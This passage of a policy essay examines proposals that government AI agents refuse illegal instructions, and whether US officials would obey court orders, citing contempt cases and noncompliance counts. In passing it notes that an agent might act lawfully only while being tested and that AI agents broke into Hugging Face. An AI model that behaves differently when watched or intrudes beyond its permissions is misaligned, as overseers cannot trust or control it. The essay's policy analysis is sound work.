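O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before AI agents exercise government power, somebody should verify that they will refuse illegal instructions. Such an agent could search a suspect's files under a warrant but would refuse to search a journalist's files without one.

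Deciding which laws an agent should follow is difficult because legal codes are enormous and sometimes contradictory. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, says an agent need follow only "some defined set" of rules. That makes the task manageable, but somebody has to choose the set, and the choice is political. Bans on unlawful killing and warrantless searches would be easier to agree on than the limits of a President's emergency powers.

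Who decides what a rule means is a harder question. Under Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, the President and the Attorney General provide "authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch". If AI agents accept those interpretations, a President could overcome their refusals with a legal memorandum. If they form their own, a developer's training decisions would override elected officials on disputed questions. A reasonable compromise is for agents to refuse only clear violations and send doubtful cases to a named person who would be responsible for the decision, although the President would choose that person.

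Training may also fail to produce reliable obedience to law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) considers the legal part of the proposal feasible but doubts that developers can embed compliance durably, since an agent might behave lawfully only while being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face suggest that existing methods are unreliable. A government that holds a model's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing, so any verification would have to continue after the agency took possession.

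A developer that built such refusals into its product would also take a legal risk. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, officials could argue that an agent trained to question their orders is a supply chain risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring lawful refusals in agents the government buys, which would also take the decision away from individual companies.

### Would the government obey a judgment?

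A plaintiff who wins an injunction still needs officials to obey it. A judge can hold an official who disobeys in contempt. Civil contempt uses fines or jail to force compliance. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the President can pardon it.

Judges have rarely imposed serious penalties on federal agencies. For *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, Parrillo searched thousands of cases. He found more than 80 contempt findings but only 12 attempts to fine an agency, and appeals courts consistently blocked the fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017). One reason is sovereign immunity, because Congress has not clearly consented to such payments. According to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, Parrillo concluded that the contempt findings still deterred officials by shaming them, but this effect depends on officials feeling ashamed.

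A further problem with jailing an official is that the US marshals who enforce court orders have worked under the Attorney General since 1861, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Federal law requires marshals to carry out lawful court orders, so a President who told them not to would be asking them to break the law, and nobody knows how they would respond.

Courts can take some steps without the marshals. Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* explains that a judge could bar government lawyers from a case or enter judgment against the government. It also argues that judges could appoint their own deputies to enforce an order, but warns that this might lead to an armed standoff with federal officers. Noll's *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (2025) also supports appointing deputies. These powers are largely untested against a resisting President, and a judge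 would be reckless to send a few deputies to a guarded military laboratory.

The Trump administration's record of obeying court orders since January 2025 is poor. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reports an Associated Press review of its first 15 months. Trial judges found that the administration had violated their orders in at least 31 policy lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked the government's actions. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. Former judges and scholars could recall only a few violations in a full term under earlier presidents.

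*1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports a count of 1,444 immigration cases in which judges documented noncompliance. They include failures to return property and late releases as well as more deliberate defiance. In September 2026 a Trump-appointed judge held the administration in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker a second time despite three court orders, according to Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026).

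The White House says it complies with lawful rulings. Its defenders point out that higher courts sided with the government in 15 of the 31 policy lawsuits, by allowing the policy or limiting the judge's response. This is a fair criticism of some of the original orders, but it doesn't justify disobeying them, because a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court lifts it.

The most important contempt dispute concerns Judge James Boasberg's inquiry into who decided not to turn around the March 2025 flights to El Salvador. In April 2026 a D.C. Circuit panel told him to stop. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues that senior Justice Department officials had planned to prevent judicial review and that the panel in effect condoned it. The full court heard the case on 29 September and often seemed sceptical of the government,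 according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). A government lawyer argued that only prosecutors can investigate a crime. If that is right, the Justice Department would decide whether anyone investigates its own officials. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Officials could more easily disobey an order against a secret AI project without getting caught. When officials deport someone illegally, a relative or lawyer usually notices, but if a judge ordered the project to delete the hacked company's files, nobody outside it could easily check.

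Judges have traditionally presumed that officials carry out their duties properly, so many would accept a sworn statement that the files were gone. That trust has weakened. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Just Security, 2025, updated 2026) lists 90 cases, excluding the recent wave of detention suits, in which judges distrusted what the government told them. A sceptical judge could appoint a security-cleared expert to inspect the servers, but the agency would have to give the expert access and identify every server that might hold a copy.
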